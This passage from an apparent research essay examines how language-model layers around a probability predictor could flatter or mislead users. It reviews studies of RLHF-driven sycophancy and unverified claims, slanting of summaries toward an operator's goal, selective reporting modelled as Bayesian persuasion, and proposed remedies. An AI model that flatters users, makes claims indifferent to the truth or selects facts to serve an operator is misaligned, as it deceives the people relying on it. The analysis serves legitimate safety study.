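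None of these experiments included a user hoping for good news. GPT-5.4's result suggests that a capable model can choose a fair phrase from a list, but it doesn't show whether a chat assistant would be fair when writing freely to someone who wants their plan to succeed.

### What training for approval does to the claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of training a model to satisfy users. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to the truth. In the main experiment, set in a simulated shop, a user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had private information about whether the cheapest product had it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small open model, claimed that the feature was present, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method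 of training on approval.

| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of replies received the highest satisfaction rating after the training, a 48% increase.

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model internally computed about the feature by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to each answer. These internal estimates changed much less than the claims did. The training mainly weakened the connection between the estimates and the claims.

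Their Bullshit Index measures this connection. Let p be the model's internal probability that a statement is true, and let y be 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between p and y across many statements. Suppose a model's internal probabilities for four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it affirms the two likely statements and denies the two unlikely ones, the index is 0.01. If it also affirms the statement at 0.2, the index rises to 0.35. If it affirms only the statements at 0.9 and 0.1, the index is 1, because its claims are then unrelated to its estimates. A model that always claimed the opposite of its estimates would score near 0, since the index measures indifference and not lying. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

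In the Scientist AI, the predictor would supply p and the writing model would supply y. Making the predictor more accurate would not stop the writing model's claims from drifting away from p. One advantage of the separation is that p is an explicit number, so developers can record it and compare it with what the assistant wrote, whereas researchers who study ordinary models have to infer p.

The percentages don't apply to current commercial assistants, because Liang and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and trained them for immediate user satisfaction. The effect also depended on the setting. Empty rhetoric (fluent language without substance) rose by 39.8% in the shop but by only about 9.4% across 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant.

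Instructions can have similar effects without further training. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a company that sells business loans deployed the houseplant assistant, its instructions to the writing model could create the same conflict.

A friendly tone can also reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models fine-tuned for warmth gave more wrong answers. The effect was about twice as large when the user stated a belief (a logistic regression coefficient of 0.220, compared with 0.106 for the original questions). Developers who make the writing model warmer should therefore retest whether its replies match the predictor's numbers.

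### Stated confidence and internal confidence

Ordinary models often overstate their confidence even when there is no user to please. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answered 16% to 29% of the questions on a difficult multiple-choice test correctly. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they had assigned to their answers.

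A model's internal activations are often a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations could still partly separate right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

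*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used such a signal to correct models' stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence to match a model's internal estimate of its own accuracy improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. The study also found that asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence in one step worsened calibration. The internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence, which had been weakly aligned, became nearly opposite.

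A probability-only predictor avoids this readout problem because its output is the estimate. Ordinary code could copy the number into a fixed template, but the problem returns when a language model paraphrases the number or writes sentences around it.

Researchers have a measure that developers could adapt to test those sentences. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the formula

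F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|,

where the sum runs over the L assertions in a reply. Here dec(s) is the probability a reader would give assertion s from its wording alone, and conf(s) is the model's internal confidence in it. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version that gives equal weight to each level of confidence.

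For the houseplant reply, the predictor's 0.10 would replace conf(s). If readers of the hopeful wording estimated the probability at 0.45, that reply would score 0.65. The formula applies only to assertions, so it can't score "I love this!"

### The predictor as the writer

Developers could try to get text from the predictor instead of using a separate writing model. Bengio and colleagues claim in their July 2026 paper (Claim 4.9) that this is possible in principle, because the predictor's answers contain the information an ordinary language model uses to choose its next word.

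Let s be the text so far and w a possible next word. Define the proposition y_w as "the text continues with w". It is true if the speaker goes on to write any one of the complete texts that begin with s followed by w. In logical terms, y_w is all of those complete texts joined by "or". The speaker can write only one of them, so their probabilities add up:

Q(y_w | x, s) = Σ Q(the speaker writes c | x, s), summed over every complete text c that begins with s and w.

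Calculating this for every possible w gives a next-word distribution like that of an ordinary language model. The scaffold can draw a word from the distribution, add it to s and repeat until the text is finished. Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement and haven't tested it. A direct implementation would need a separate query for every word in the vocabulary at every step, unless the network computed all the probabilities together.

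Suppose x says that a friend of the founder is replying to the houseplant plan, and the text so far is "Your plan is". The predictor might return these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| great | 0.45 |
| interesting | 0.30 |
| ambitious | 0.20 |
| unlikely | 0.05 |

Each number can be an accurate forecast of what friends write, but none of them is about profits, and the probability that the business becomes profitable is still 0.10. A scaffold that draws words at random from this distribution will call the plan great 45% of the time, and one that always takes the most probable word will do so every time.

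This happens because the queries are about communication acts, so they cover only what people say. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that ordinary language models have the same limit: a prompt can change the persona, but the answer is still what a person would say.

A designer could choose a better speaker, such as an accountant who knows that the chance is 10% and never flatters clients. That would probably remove much of the praise, but the predictor's forecast would draw on how real accountants write, including how they soften bad news. The choice of speaker would also determine how flattering the assistant is, even though the predictor is unchanged.

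Fornasiere and colleagues note that text sampled in this way often shows goal-directed behavior because it imitates people, who have goals. For public access to the Scientist AI, they suggest allowing only queries in factual syntax and blocking questions about how agents behave. If those rules also applied to the conversational layer, they would rule out this method of writing.

### How much flattery comes from imitation

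The predictor's training would not reward approval, so any flattery in text written this way would come only from imitation. Ordinary language models give some idea of how much flattery imitation produces, because developers train them in stages. A base model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good replies. Preference training later uses pairs of replies in which one is marked as better.

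In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested saved versions of three open models from each stage of training. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the ranges below cover all three.

| Sycophantic behavior | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% |
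| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion (50% is neutral) | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% |
| Validating users, avoiding direct advice or accepting their premises | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of it was already there.

The base models' scores should be read with some caution. A weak model may abandon a correct answer because it had little basis for it. When a prompt opens with someone describing their views, a base model may be continuing in that person's voice rather than deferring to them. Even so, the results give little reason to expect neutral text from a system that has only learned to imitate.

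Supervised fine-tuning, which used roughly 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, had the largest effect on advice. Yang and colleagues also identified a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated this direction most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning. They tended to contain personas, subjective material and words such as "pleased" and "glad".

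Approval may still be an indirect cause. Larger commercial models, which had gone through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data. A small model that copies their replies can pick up the effects of approval training without going through it. The predictor would have a similar problem if the scaffold used it to predict an AI assistant's reply, because an accurate forecast would include the habits of existing assistants.

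Other evidence conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found sycophancy in pretrained models, and a later test of OpenAI's base models that did not reproduce the result. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training amplified sycophancy. In OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues studied themselves, agreement with users' opinions rose most during a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. The cause probably differs between models, so developers would have to test any writing model they chose.

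### How the user's opinion enters the answer

A writing model that receives the predictor's number usually receives the user's message too. Two studies trace how a stated opinion affects ordinary models, which process a prompt through a series of layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared internal activations with and without a user's incorrect opinion. The activations barely differed in the early and middle layers but diverged sharply in the final ones. With the opinion present, the models never developed a strong preference for the correct answer.

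*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the opinion reaches the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, several layers before the model retrieves that answer. The opinion then biases the retrieval. This suggests that the opinion helps form the answer, so sycophancy can be more than polite wording around a conclusion the model has already reached.

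Telling the writing model that someone other than the user will read its reply may not reduce flattery. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested whether models answer differently depending on who they are told will judge the response. The models still used the information in the prompt even when they were no longer acting directly as the user's assistant.

Developers could also change the activations. Yang and colleagues added the sycophancy direction to their models' activations or subtracted it, then had another model score the replies to 20 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding it raised the average score from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but hardly changed OLMo 3's. Subtracting it lowered the scores by only 5 to 11 points.

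Withholding the user's message from the writing model would be more direct. A model that received only "profitable within three years: 10%" would have no user opinion to agree with, but it would also be unable to address the user's particular worries or suggest changes to the plan.

### A generator with a truth check

The third way of writing is closest to LawZero's design. The generator drafts sentences, and the scaffold releases those to which the predictor assigns a high enough probability. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator need not be trustworthy because the predictor checks its output. They compare the arrangement to proof systems and to the separation of powers, in which an independent court evaluates the charges that the executive brings. The generator could even be the ordinary language model from the first method.

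This would be a real improvement. If a draft said "most subscription businesses are profitable within a year", the predictor could give the claim a low probability and the scaffold could remove it. Liang and colleagues' shop experiment suggests that such claims do harm. By their estimate, unverified claims were among the kinds of misleading language that most reduced the value of users' choices, both before and after RLHF.

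However, proofs and conversations differ in an important way. If every step of a proof is valid, the theorem is true, and nothing else about the proof matters to the verifier. A reply can contain only true assertions and still give the wrong impression, because much of its effect comes from parts that assert nothing:

- **Praise:** "I love this!" expresses enthusiasm and makes no claim about the business.
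- **Encouragement:** "Go for it!" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false.
- **Tone:** "A 10% chance!" and "Only a 10% chance" report the same number.
- **Emphasis:** "Only one in ten such businesses succeeds, but yours has loyal customers" leaves a better impression than "Yours has loyal customers, but only one in ten such businesses succeeds."

Rewording these parts as statements about the speaker doesn't help, because "The assistant said 'Go for it!'" becomes true as soon as the assistant says it, so it would pass any truth check.

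The scaffold could instead delete every sentence that isn't true or false. That would remove "I love this!" along with greetings and condolences. It wouldn't affect emphasis, since both sentences about loyal customers contain the same claims. It also wouldn't stop a generator from misleading users by choosing which true statements to include.

It is unclear how much the remaining praise would matter. In the shop, empty rhetoric had no significant effect on the value of users' choices, and true but misleading statements did the most damage after RLHF. But those choices were purchases, and someone deciding whether to invest their savings in their own idea may respond to praise differently.

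Pressure for approval can also return through the way the scaffold chooses between acceptable drafts. Suppose 20 drafts pass the truth check and the scaffold sends the one that users are likely to rate highest. That draft will tend to be the most pleasing in ways the check doesn't test. Training the generator on user ratings would have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues give calibration and predicted harm as examples of auditable criteria for the scaffold, but not user approval. An auditor could therefore object to a rule that picks the best-liked draft, but would also have to examine how developers trained the generator.

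### Scoring the effect on the reader

The predictor can also assign probabilities to propositions about how a draft would affect its reader. For the houseplant reply, the scaffold could submit "this sentence would leave the reader overestimating the chance of success" or, more precisely, "after reading this draft, the user would put the chance of success above 20%".

Some users would be that optimistic whatever the assistant wrote, so the useful comparison is with the plain wording. Suppose the predictor gives the precise proposition a probability of 0.25 for the plain wording, 0.60 for the hopeful one and 0.80 for the flattering one. A scaffold that rejected any draft more than 0.10 above the plain wording would reject both the hopeful and the flattering drafts. This test covers the effects of tone, praise and emphasis without anyone having to decide whether any of them is true.

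Another proposition to evaluate is "the assistant would have written this compliment even if the plan were bad." Praise is informative only if good plans receive it more often than bad ones. If the assistant calls 90% of good plans great, but also 85% of bad ones, hearing "great" should raise the estimated chance of success only from 10% to 10.5%. A user who thinks the assistant praises just 20% of bad plans would raise it to 33%. The flattery works because the user overestimates how selective the assistant is. Developers can test for this by giving the writing software the same plan with different probabilities of success and comparing the compliments.

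These propositions are harder to score than facts about businesses because they concern people's beliefs, and the training data contain few verified facts about what people believe. Users also differ, and the scaffold may have little information about the one it is answering. A long conversation could greatly shift a user's estimate even if each sentence stays below the threshold.

Choosing replies only for their effect on the reader could favor false ones. Suppose the true chance is 10%, and the scaffold picks the draft predicted to bring the user's estimate closest to that. A very optimistic user might discount bad news so heavily that "you have almost no chance" would bring their estimate closer to 10% than the true figure would. The scaffold would therefore need to keep the truth check. Even with that check, searching for the draft that best produces a chosen belief is a form of persuasion,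 including when the belief is accurate.

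## Summaries and explanations that mislead through selection

A question such as "Should I take this drug to prevent migraines?" calls for many probabilities, covering benefits, side effects and alternatives, whereas the question about the houseplant business mainly called for one, the probability of a profit. The scaffold has to choose which ones to show the user, and that choice can sway the user even if every probability is honest and the wording is plain. A model from economics shows how far selected evidence can move someone who reasons perfectly.

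### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

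Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. After a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that makes mistakes in one direction. Suppose it always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability q when the defendant is innocent. By Bayes's rule, a result that points to guilt leaves the judge with

P(guilty | result points to guilt) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

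The prosecutor wants q to be as large as possible, because every false alarm is another conviction. But if q is too large, the judge's probability falls below 0.5 and she stops convicting. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 gives 0.7q = 0.3, so q = 3/7. The share of investigations that point to guilt is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty. Nobody has lied to her, and she has reasoned correctly. Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs about guilt average out to the starting probability of 0.3, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

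The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts whenever her probability of guilt reaches a threshold. In the 40% of cases that end in acquittal, that probability drops to 0, which doesn't hurt the prosecutor because the judge would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway. In the other 60%, it rises just far enough for her to convict.

The judge gains nothing from this. She correctly convicts all the guilty defendants (30% of cases) and correctly acquits some of the innocent ones (40% of cases), so she is right 70% of the time. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone.

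### Where a summarizer differs from the prosecutor

A patient deciding whether to take a drug also acts on a threshold, and a clinic that sells the drug wants the patient to take it. If the clinic runs the assistant, the assistant's rule for choosing what to report works like the design of the investigation. The assistant might, for example, report only three probabilities, starting with the most favorable. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention similar cases, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading policy.

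The analogy fails where it matters most for the user, because the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and allows for it, whereas someone reading a summary rarely knows how its contents were selected. If a judge believes that the investigation clears 90% of innocent defendants, when in fact it points to guilt every time, each report raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81, and she convicts everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would gain the prosecutor more than their model allows, but this limit holds only if the judge understands how he chooses what to report.

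The timing differs too. The prosecutor commits to an investigation before he knows the result, and he can't hide the result afterward. A summarizer usually has all the answers before it selects which ones to include. An alert reader could treat a missing answer about side effects as bad news, but only if they knew that the system had obtained one.

### Eight probabilities and two summaries

Suppose the predictor has assigned probabilities to eight propositions about the migraine drug. The probabilities are invented for this example, and the propositions about the user cover the next six months.

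| Proposition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The drug prevents more migraines than a placebo in patients like the user | 0.97 |
| The user will have fewer migraine days on the drug | 0.70 |
| The user's migraine days will fall by at least half on the drug | 0.35 |
| The user's migraine days would fall by at least half on a placebo | 0.22 |
| The user will have a side effect | 0.60 |
| The user will stop taking the drug because of side effects | 0.25 |
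| A side effect will put the user in hospital | 0.002 |
| An older, cheaper drug would work at least as well for the user | 0.55 |

One three-line summary of this table could read:

> There is a 97% chance that the drug prevents more migraines than a placebo.
> You have a 70% chance of fewer migraine days.
> The chance of a side effect that puts you in hospital is 0.2%.

Another could read:

> There is a 65% chance that your migraine days will not fall by half.
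> You have a 60% chance of a side effect.
> There is a 55% chance that an older, cheaper drug would work at least as well.

Most people would take the drug after reading the top summary and hesitate after reading the bottom one. Every line in both comes from the table (the 65% is 1 − 0.35), so checking each sentence for truth would flag none of them. The scaffold could select and order three of the eight propositions in 336 ways (56 selections with six orderings each), and the check provides no basis for choosing among them. Both summaries omit the placebo figure, which the user needs to see that the drug itself adds only 13 percentage points to the chance of a large improvement.

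The summarizer can also choose how finely to describe an outcome. If the drug has ten independent side effects, each with a 9% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 60%. An assistant could accurately report that figure, or it could report, just as accurately, that no single side effect has more than a 9% chance. It could likewise describe the benefit, a rise from 22% to 35%, as an increase of more than half or as one extra patient in eight.

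### Reasons that support the number but tell half the story

Selection also affects explanations. The Scientist AI can return a probability along with the generator's statements, which Bengio and colleagues call an explanation trace. The predictor scores these statements, but the generator selects them.

For a predictor whose probabilities are consistent, that decision has no effect on the final number. Let y be "the user's migraine days will fall by at least half on the drug". Then for any statement z,

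Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) Q(y | x, not z).

Suppose the generator proposes "the user's migraines depend on the protein that the drug blocks". The predictor gives this claim a probability of 0.5, and gives y a probability of 0.55 if the claim is true and 0.15 if the claim is false. The overall probability of y is then 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.35.

Suppose it proposes "the user will stop taking the drug because of side effects" instead. That has a probability of 0.25, and y has a probability of 0.05 if the user stops and 0.45 otherwise. The overall probability of y is again 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.35.

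Both explanations are accurate and lead to the same answer. But a user who reads about the protein will think the drug is well targeted, while one who reads about side effects will think it is hard to tolerate.

The system averages over sampled rounds, which could make this worse. If the scaffold displayed only one round, and the protein statement came out true in that round, the user would see a reported chance of 35% beside a reason that fits a chance of 55%.

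Bengio and colleagues address a related worry, that a model might give plausible reasons that are not its real ones. They argue that a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion must make the stated probabilities inconsistent, which the training objective penalizes. For example, a trace that cited the protein and concluded that y had a probability of 0.80 would contradict the predictor's numbers, which allow at most 0.55 even if the protein statement is true. A chain of scored steps therefore can't easily look sound at every step and still reach a false conclusion.

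This addresses made-up rationales well, but not one-sided ones. The protein trace and the side-effect trace both support 0.35, so neither breaks a consistency rule. The training rule about recorded claims makes the generator evaluate whether each claim is true, but no similar rule makes it include side effects. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a trace would omit beliefs the model can't express in words.

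There is less reason to expect the one-sidedness to favor what users want to hear, as long as developers don't train the generator on approval. A generator trained to propose whatever most improves the estimate isn't rewarded for pleasing anyone. But the statements most useful for calculating a probability may not be the ones a patient most needs to read.

### What happens to qualifications

Studies of ordinary language models show how summaries lose information when nobody asks for a slant. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. They looked for conclusions that had become broader in any of three ways:

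- a finding about a specific group became a claim about a whole category
- a result in the past tense moved into the present tense
- a description became a recommendation

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained at least one such broad conclusion. In one condition, the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
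|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Claude models were the exception, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 full medical articles with expert summaries from the digest NEJM Journal Watch. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with the experts' summaries.

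Some of these changes are minor, since a switch to the present tense was enough to count. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Other changes matter more. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

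A truth check would remove the broader claim if the predictor gave it a low probability. If the probability were high, the claim would stay, and the user still wouldn't learn that the trial lasted 26 weeks or that body mass index didn't change.

Two later studies suggest where the overgeneralization may come from. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated unqualified scientific claims more highly than laypeople or scientists did. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model and found that, in some fields, it usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. A system that can read only abstracts would therefore start from a selection the researchers had already made.

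Invented or unsupported content may be more common than selective reporting. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts forbade any information from outside the trial record. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.71 for balanced reporting of good and bad findings. With only one annotator, these scores are rough, but they are encouraging for LawZero's design because unsupported claims are the errors a predictor is best placed to catch.

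Good models can also come close to human experts at summarizing. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared summaries of medical literature by experts and by three models. The experts' summaries did slightly better, and Claude Sonnet's were comparable.

### Changes of tone and emphasis

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured whether summaries had the same overall sentiment as their sources. Averaged across models, the sentiment changed in 26% of cases. In 10%, the summary gave extra weight to the earlier part of the text, so a summary of a review that opened with praise and ended with a complaint could omit the complaint.

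An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the results for four small or old models. In their summaries of Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which does not favor the product. In their summaries of news interviews, it was from negative to neutral.

Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews overrepresent fake ones. The summaries pick out recurring themes, and fake reviews contribute more of these because they resemble one another more than real reviews do. According to a later version of the paper, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, sellers who manipulated reviews received more positive summaries than other sellers with similar ratings, and their sales ranks improved more after Amazon introduced the summaries.

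Contextualization should protect the predictor from fake reviews, because it can explain a cluster of similar reviews as the work of one seller. But if a summarizer chose the most frequently mentioned points, the fake reviews would still influence the summary, even though each line could be true, such as "many buyers praise the battery".

*Deception by Design*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews favored the seller by being more positive than the reviews themselves. The difference was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

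### When the operator has a goal

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) comes closest to testing the clinic's assistant. Each of its 160 scenarios describes someone facing a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and includes three facts in favor and three against. Twelve model configurations summarized the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once in the role of an institution that wanted a particular outcome. The instructions never told the models to mislead anyone.

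The table shows how the summaries changed under the institutional goal. Zero means no change, and positive numbers mean a shift toward what the institution wanted.

| Model | Which facts appear | Space given to favorable facts | Favorable facts first | Favorable wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek v4 (thinking) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

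The models hardly ever dropped an unfavorable fact. Even the largest shift, in Llama 3.1 8B, amounts to about one fact in every 11 summaries. The models changed the order of facts more, and the wording most. DeepSeek's ordering figure of 0.17 means that if a favorable fact came before an unfavorable one in 50 of 100 pairs under neutral instructions, it would do so in 67 under the institutional goal.

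It is encouraging that the models kept the facts, but the task made this easy. Six short facts fit in a summary, so a model could pursue the goal without omitting any. A predictor can score hundreds of propositions about a treatment, and any summary has to omit nearly all of them. *JANUS* doesn't show which ones a model with a goal would keep.

### Effects on readers

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether slanted summaries change decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The researchers chose examples in which the summary drastically changed the framing, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary.

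A larger experiment found smaller effects. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary that emphasized benefits, one that emphasized harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, the benefit version made attitudes more favorable by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The harm version made attitudes less favorable by 0.27 standard deviations. Only the harm version clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

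A summary at the top of the page affected attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, although the difference was clear only for the harm version. Order can therefore influence readers even if the content is the same, so the reordering in *JANUS* could influence them too.

### Remedies

Better prompts don't reliably solve the problem. Asking for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, and Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies without finding one that worked in every case. One of the better ones split the source into three parts and gave each an equal share of the summary. This gives the end of a text as much space as the beginning, but it doesn't ensure that the summary includes the most important point.

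Users who have read only the summary can't tell what is missing from it, so their ratings won't reveal omissions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that overall preference ratings may reward fluent text even when it covers too little of the source.

If the list of probabilities to report is fixed before the answers are known, the assistant can't drop one because it is unwelcome. For any question about a drug, the scaffold could always report the chance of a large improvement with and without the drug, the chance of stopping because of side effects, the chance of serious harm, and how the drug compares with the best alternative. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a precedent from medicine, where major journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

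Committing to a list in advance isn't enough. The prosecutor also fixes his investigation in advance and in public, and he still doubles the number of convictions. A company that sells the drug could write a list with five benefits and one side effect. It would be safer for someone with no stake in the decision to write the list and publish it so that users know what to expect. A fixed list will also miss unusual cases, such as the infected knee in the earlier example. The scaffold could handle these by letting the generator add propositions but never remove them.

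**Require the strongest contrary proposition.** For an explanation trace, the scaffold can calculate how much a statement z counts against the conclusion y:

Q(z | x) × [Q(y | x) − Q(y | x, z)].

This score is large if z is likely and would greatly lower the probability of y. In the migraine example, "the user will stop taking the drug because of side effects" scores 0.25 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.075, and "the user's migraines do not depend on the protein" scores 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.15) = 0.10. A system that cited the protein as a reason for hope would therefore have to add that there is a 50% chance the protein isn't involved, in which case the chance of a large improvement falls to 15%.

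The formula works less well for a summary that people will use to make a decision. The existence of an older, cheaper drug may be the best reason not to take the new one, but it isn't evidence against the claim that the new one beats a placebo. The scaffold needs the user's priorities to find the strongest argument against a choice. It should also show how probable the contrary statement is, so that a rule meant to prevent one-sidedness doesn't give a remote possibility the same prominence as a likely one.

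**Showing what was left out.** The predictor's answers are a list of propositions and numbers, so the scaffold could easily add "5 of 8 answers not shown" with a link to the rest. Many users wouldn't open the link, but auditors could. They could also run the assistant with and without the operator's instructions, as Giannouris and colleagues did, and compare which answers reached the user. Finally, they could use the predictor to compare how the summary and the full table would affect a reader.

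Such a disclosure covers only the propositions for which the system requested probabilities. If the user is trying to become pregnant and none of the eight propositions is about pregnancy, the full table will still look complete.

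## How much a conversation adds to a number: experiments with people

In a conversation, a user can object, ask for reasons and raise worries, and the assistant can respond. To measure what this adds to a probability, researchers would have to give people the same honest probabilities with and without the conversation. No published experiment appears to do that. The closest experiments put a chat interface around a separate predictive model. Others measure how explanations, flattery and deliberate persuasion affect people who read or talk to ordinary language models.

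### Chat around a separate model

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), tested a setup much like a conversational layer on a predictor. They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants first decided on their own, then saw a separate model's prediction and could change their answer. The model was right 70% of the time.

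All participants saw the verdict, but only some could explore the reasons for it. One group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which features of the application mattered most. Two groups got these explanations from a scripted chat with buttons, which for one group also referred to the features the participant had relied on. Another group could ask GPT-4 questions in their own words, and it fetched the explanations and put them into words.

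| What participants had besides the verdict | Switched when the model was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat that used their own criteria | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% |

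All four explanation interfaces made people follow the model more, including when it was wrong. Participants who saw only the verdict kept a correct answer of their own 57% of the time, compared with 11% for those who chatted with GPT-4. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

The GPT-4 group spent the most time on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for the group shown only the verdict. Yet of the groups given explanations, the GPT-4 group had the weakest match between the features participants considered important and those that most influenced the model's output. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do.

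The difference between the dashboard (29%) and GPT-4 (11%) is the closest available measure of what free conversation adds, because both groups could get the same kinds of explanation. But each group had about 60 people, and GPT-4 elaborated on the explanations, so their content differed too.

The loan model also gave verdicts rather than probabilities. "Creditworthy" looks the same whether the model's estimate is 51% or 99%, but someone who sees 51% has good reason to trust their own judgment. Showing people honest probabilities might prevent some of this over-reliance, but the experiment didn't test that.

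### Discussing a forecast

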